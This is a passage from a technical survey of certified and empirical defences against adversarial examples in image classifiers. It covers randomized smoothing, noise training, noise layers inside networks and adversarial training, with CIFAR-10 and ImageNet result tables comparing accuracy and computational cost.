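Sutton and colleagues argued that random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples in high dimensions, and extended the argument to defences that add noise at prediction time. At σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is typically at a distance of 13.9 from the original, about 24 times the safe radius in the example above, so almost none of the copies will land on a particular adversarial example close to the original.

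The vote can be reliable even if the noisy copies miss the base classifier's adversarial examples. It estimates a single number, $p_A$, with a precision that depends on the number of copies and not on the number of pixels, much as a poll's precision hardly depends on the size of the country. If the base classifier assigns the top class to 99,000 of 100,000 copies, $p_A$ is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.57. The base classifier may have many adversarial examples within that distance that no copy has found. The theorem guarantees only that they are too rare to change the result of the vote. Sutton and colleagues are right about the base classifier, but their argument does not undermine the certificate.

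Dimension does matter for attacks with an L-infinity limit. A certificate that covers every change of up to 8/255 per value needs an L2 radius of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, three times the 0.58 in the example, and 12.2 on ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under stronger noise, and prove that doubling an image's width and height allows twice the σ and twice the certified radius. But the radius needed to cover a given L-infinity limit also doubles, so higher resolution gives no advantage against such attacks.

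### Training on noise and choosing σ

The theorem holds for a network trained only on clean images, but the radius would usually be useless. Such a network often misclassifies noisy images because they look unlike its training data, so $p_A$ is low. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), standard smoothing could certify a much smaller share of images when the base classifier had been trained without noise.

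Gaussian-noise training is well suited to this task. If $p_y(x+\delta)$ is the softmax probability of the correct class on a noisy copy, then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[p_y(x+\delta)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[\log p_y(x+\delta)\bigr]$$

The right side is the negative of the Gaussian-noise training loss, so lowering that loss raises a lower bound on the average probability of the correct class. This average approximates the correct class's share of the vote. Noise training does little to move a distant boundary, but the vote only requires the network to be accurate on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues got the best results by using the same σ in training and in the vote. Training with too little noise did more harm than training with too much.

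The noise strength sets the balance between clean accuracy and radius. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
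| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros reflect a limit set by sampling. At σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.95. Stronger noise raises the limit but obscures more of the image, and clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47%.

### Certified results since 2019

On ImageNet, the 2019 method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. Most of the later improvement came from removing the noise before classification. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues placed a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. Without further training, this combination certified 71%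 of images at the same radius.

Denoising mistakes can give the classifier images unlike those it learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise that led to the most damaging mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They certified 74% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, with 79% clean accuracy. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the standard error is about four points and the lead over the 2022 result may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, with 500 images, they certified 62.8% at 0.5 and 46.6% at 1.0, with 75.2% clean accuracy. An older method, SmoothAdv, which trains the base classifier on adversarial examples built to change the vote, had already reached 63.4% at 0.5.

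Different images tolerate different amounts of noise, so a single σ suits some better than others. Choosing σ separately for each image would address this, but an attacker might then alter the image to change the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the certificate remains valid if the chosen σ is constant within the certified radius. The method uses a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that choice, and the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii.

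On CIFAR-10, their method had 70.5% clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 45.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 8.8% at 1.75. A fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.0% at 0.5 but nothing at 1.75, while a fixed σ of 1.0 certified 7.3% at 1.75 but had only 48.0% clean accuracy. A developer who knows the likely size of an attack may still do better with a fixed σ. A radius of 1.75 is just enough to cover the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255, so such smoothing can guarantee very little against attacks of that size. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) similarly says that smoothing can certify only against small attacks and reduces accuracy on legitimate inputs.

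Lin and colleagues avoid sampling by replacing the noisy copies with a calculation based on a single pass through the network, which ran up to 494 times faster on small devices. The calculation treats most of the network as linear around the image, and linear approximations can fail badly under noise this strong. The guarantee, which Lin and colleagues describe as formal, bounds the vote share of the approximation rather than that of the real network, so their certified figures are not comparable with those from sampling.

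Lipschitz networks also avoid sampling, but they don't have this problem. Their layers limit how fast the output can change with the input. If the lead of the top class can change by at most $L$ per unit of L2 distance, a lead of $m$ guarantees a radius of $m/L$. Computing this radius takes only one pass through the network (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). The limit also restricts what the network can learn. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales the approach to billions of parameters and beat earlier Lipschitz networks on nearly every measure. The exception was CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42, where the best result without generated training images was 49.0%. Smoothing with a denoiser certified more images at the larger radius of 0.5, but it used a pretrained diffusion model and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

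### Noise inside the network

Some defences add noise to a network's internal signals, with or without adding it to the input. Random Self-Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds Gaussian noise before the convolutional layers in training and at prediction time, then averages the predictions from several passes. They reported high accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Parametric Noise Injection (2019) learns how much noise to add to each layer and combines this with adversarial training. The paper introducing it reported higher accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs than with adversarial training alone.

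The Carlini-Wagner attack is a weak test of a random defence, as the results on random resizing showed. These claims need testing with attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise. Such attacks more than halved the accuracy of Stalder and colleagues' network. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists randomization among several kinds of defence that mostly failed against adaptive attacks.

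Cohen and colleagues classify Random Self-Ensemble as a heuristic without proven guarantees. Their theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so a smoothed network may contain noise layers. But its radius depends on the noise added to the input.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the most damaging perturbation within a limit ε:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

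Gaussian-noise training averages the loss over $\delta$, whereas this formula takes the maximum. The difference is large in high dimensions. The linear classifier described earlier has a lead of 10 and a gradient of length 50, so its boundary is 0.2 from the image. With σ = 0.05, noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 2.8, but the average loss is only 0.00096. A perturbation of length 0.25 in the worst direction reduces the lead to −2.5 and produces a loss of 2.58. This perturbation is 11 times shorter than the noise, but its loss is about 2,700 times larger, so training on it strongly pushes the boundary away from the image.

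No efficient method finds the exact maximum for a deep network, so training approximates it, usually with PGD. A $K$-step attack adds $K$ forward and backward passes to every update. With ten steps, adversarial training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, but the finished network needs only one pass per prediction.

The choice of ε has much the same effect as the choice of σ in smoothing. Each of the first five rows below is a separate CIFAR-10 network from *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026), and all five use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. All the attacks had a limit of 8/255.

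| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.37% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 94.67% | 14.12% | 7.42% |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.22% | 28.29% | 19.96% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 90.91% | 39.79% | 31.49% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 86.40% | 45.09% | 37.51% |
| Threat Conditional Network | 94.56% | 46.63% | 24.47% |

The bottom row is their own method, which trains one network on a range of limits and gives it the limit as an extra input. It seems to avoid the trade-off, with nearly the clean accuracy of ordinary training and the best result under PGD. In another setting it did even better under PGD, with 94.19% clean and 48.27% robust accuracy, but Hou and Liu give no AutoAttack result for that setting.

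AutoAttack reverses the comparison, reducing the Threat Conditional Network's robust accuracy to 24.47%, 13 points below that of ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that their network matches or surpasses the best adversarially trained one under all three attacks they used. PGD evidently missed many of the network's errors, and gradient masking is one possible reason.

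The clean and robust figures also come from different settings of the network. Hou and Liu set the limit to zero for clean images and 8/255 for attacked ones, but users of a deployed classifier would not know which setting to use. They tested fixed settings on a smaller network, ResNet-18. With the limit set to zero, it had 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% robust accuracy under PGD. With the limit set to 8/255, it had 87.44% clean and 45.16% robust accuracy, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary adversarial training. At that fixed setting, clean accuracy therefore improved by about three points rather than ten, and there is no AutoAttack result.

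### The best published results at 8/255

The baselines in that study are well below the best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, ranks a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 71.1% robust accuracy, and one by Wang and colleagues (2023) second, with 70.7%. The tracker lists only three results, so it may omit better ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives the same figure for the second network and treats it as the state of the art. *VanillaBench* found lower robust accuracy on this task (27% to 64%, with clean accuracy between 82% and 94%), presumably because it covered different models.

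Much of the progress has come from extra data. An older copy of the leaderboard, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, includes a 2019 network with the same architecture as Hou and Liu's that was also trained on additional unlabelled images. It had 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. A much smaller network from 2021 reached 58.50% robust accuracy after training on 100 million generated images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

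Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues looked at training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation was enough to fool the network. Using weaker perturbations on these images hardly changed robust accuracy, and it raised clean accuracy when the strength was chosen appropriately. Weakening the perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

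### Comparing the costs

Randomized smoothing needs most of its computation at prediction time. Training the base classifier on noise takes about as much computation as ordinary training, but every certificate requires thousands of passes through the network. At 15 seconds per image, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes almost two days. A diffusion denoiser adds computation to each pass. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing with only 10,000 noisy copies on a newer graphics card, and 23 seconds for their own method. Adversarial training adds a lot of computation during training but none at prediction time.

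Adding noise at prediction time gives a certified accuracy, which is a lower bound that holds against any attack within the radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Adversarial training is tested with AutoAttack, which gives an upper bound because a better attack could reduce the accuracy further. SmoothAdv combines the two methods and reaches 63.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. This is about 20 points above the best result from noise training alone, though the training may also have differed in other ways.

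Only rows of the table with the same test are comparable. $K$ is the number of attack steps per update, and a training cost of 1 equals that of ordinary training on the same data. The table has no row for Gaussian noise used only in training, because the closest experiment, by Cheng and colleagues, used PGD.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training cost | Passes per answer |
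|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | Ordinary training, Hou and Liu | 95.37% | 0.00% | 1 | 1 |
| L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, Hou and Liu | 86.40% | 37.51% | About $K+1$ | 1 |
| L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | Adversarial training with unlabelled images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | About $K+1$, on more data | 1 |
| L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | Peng and colleagues, 2023 | Not listed | 71.1% | Not listed | 1 |
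| L2 0.5, certified | Noise training and vote, σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues | 77% | 42% | About 1 | 100,000 |
| L2 0.5, certified | Pretrained denoiser and vote, σ = 0.25, tested by Sun and colleagues | 86.6% | 57.0% | None beyond the pretrained models | 10,000 |
| L2 0.5, certified | Denoiser and classifier trained on worst-case noise, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 75.2% | 62.8% | Fine-tuning with one attack step per update | 10,000 |
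| L2 0.5, certified | SmoothAdv | 80.1% | 63.4% | Attack steps through noisy copies | Not listed |
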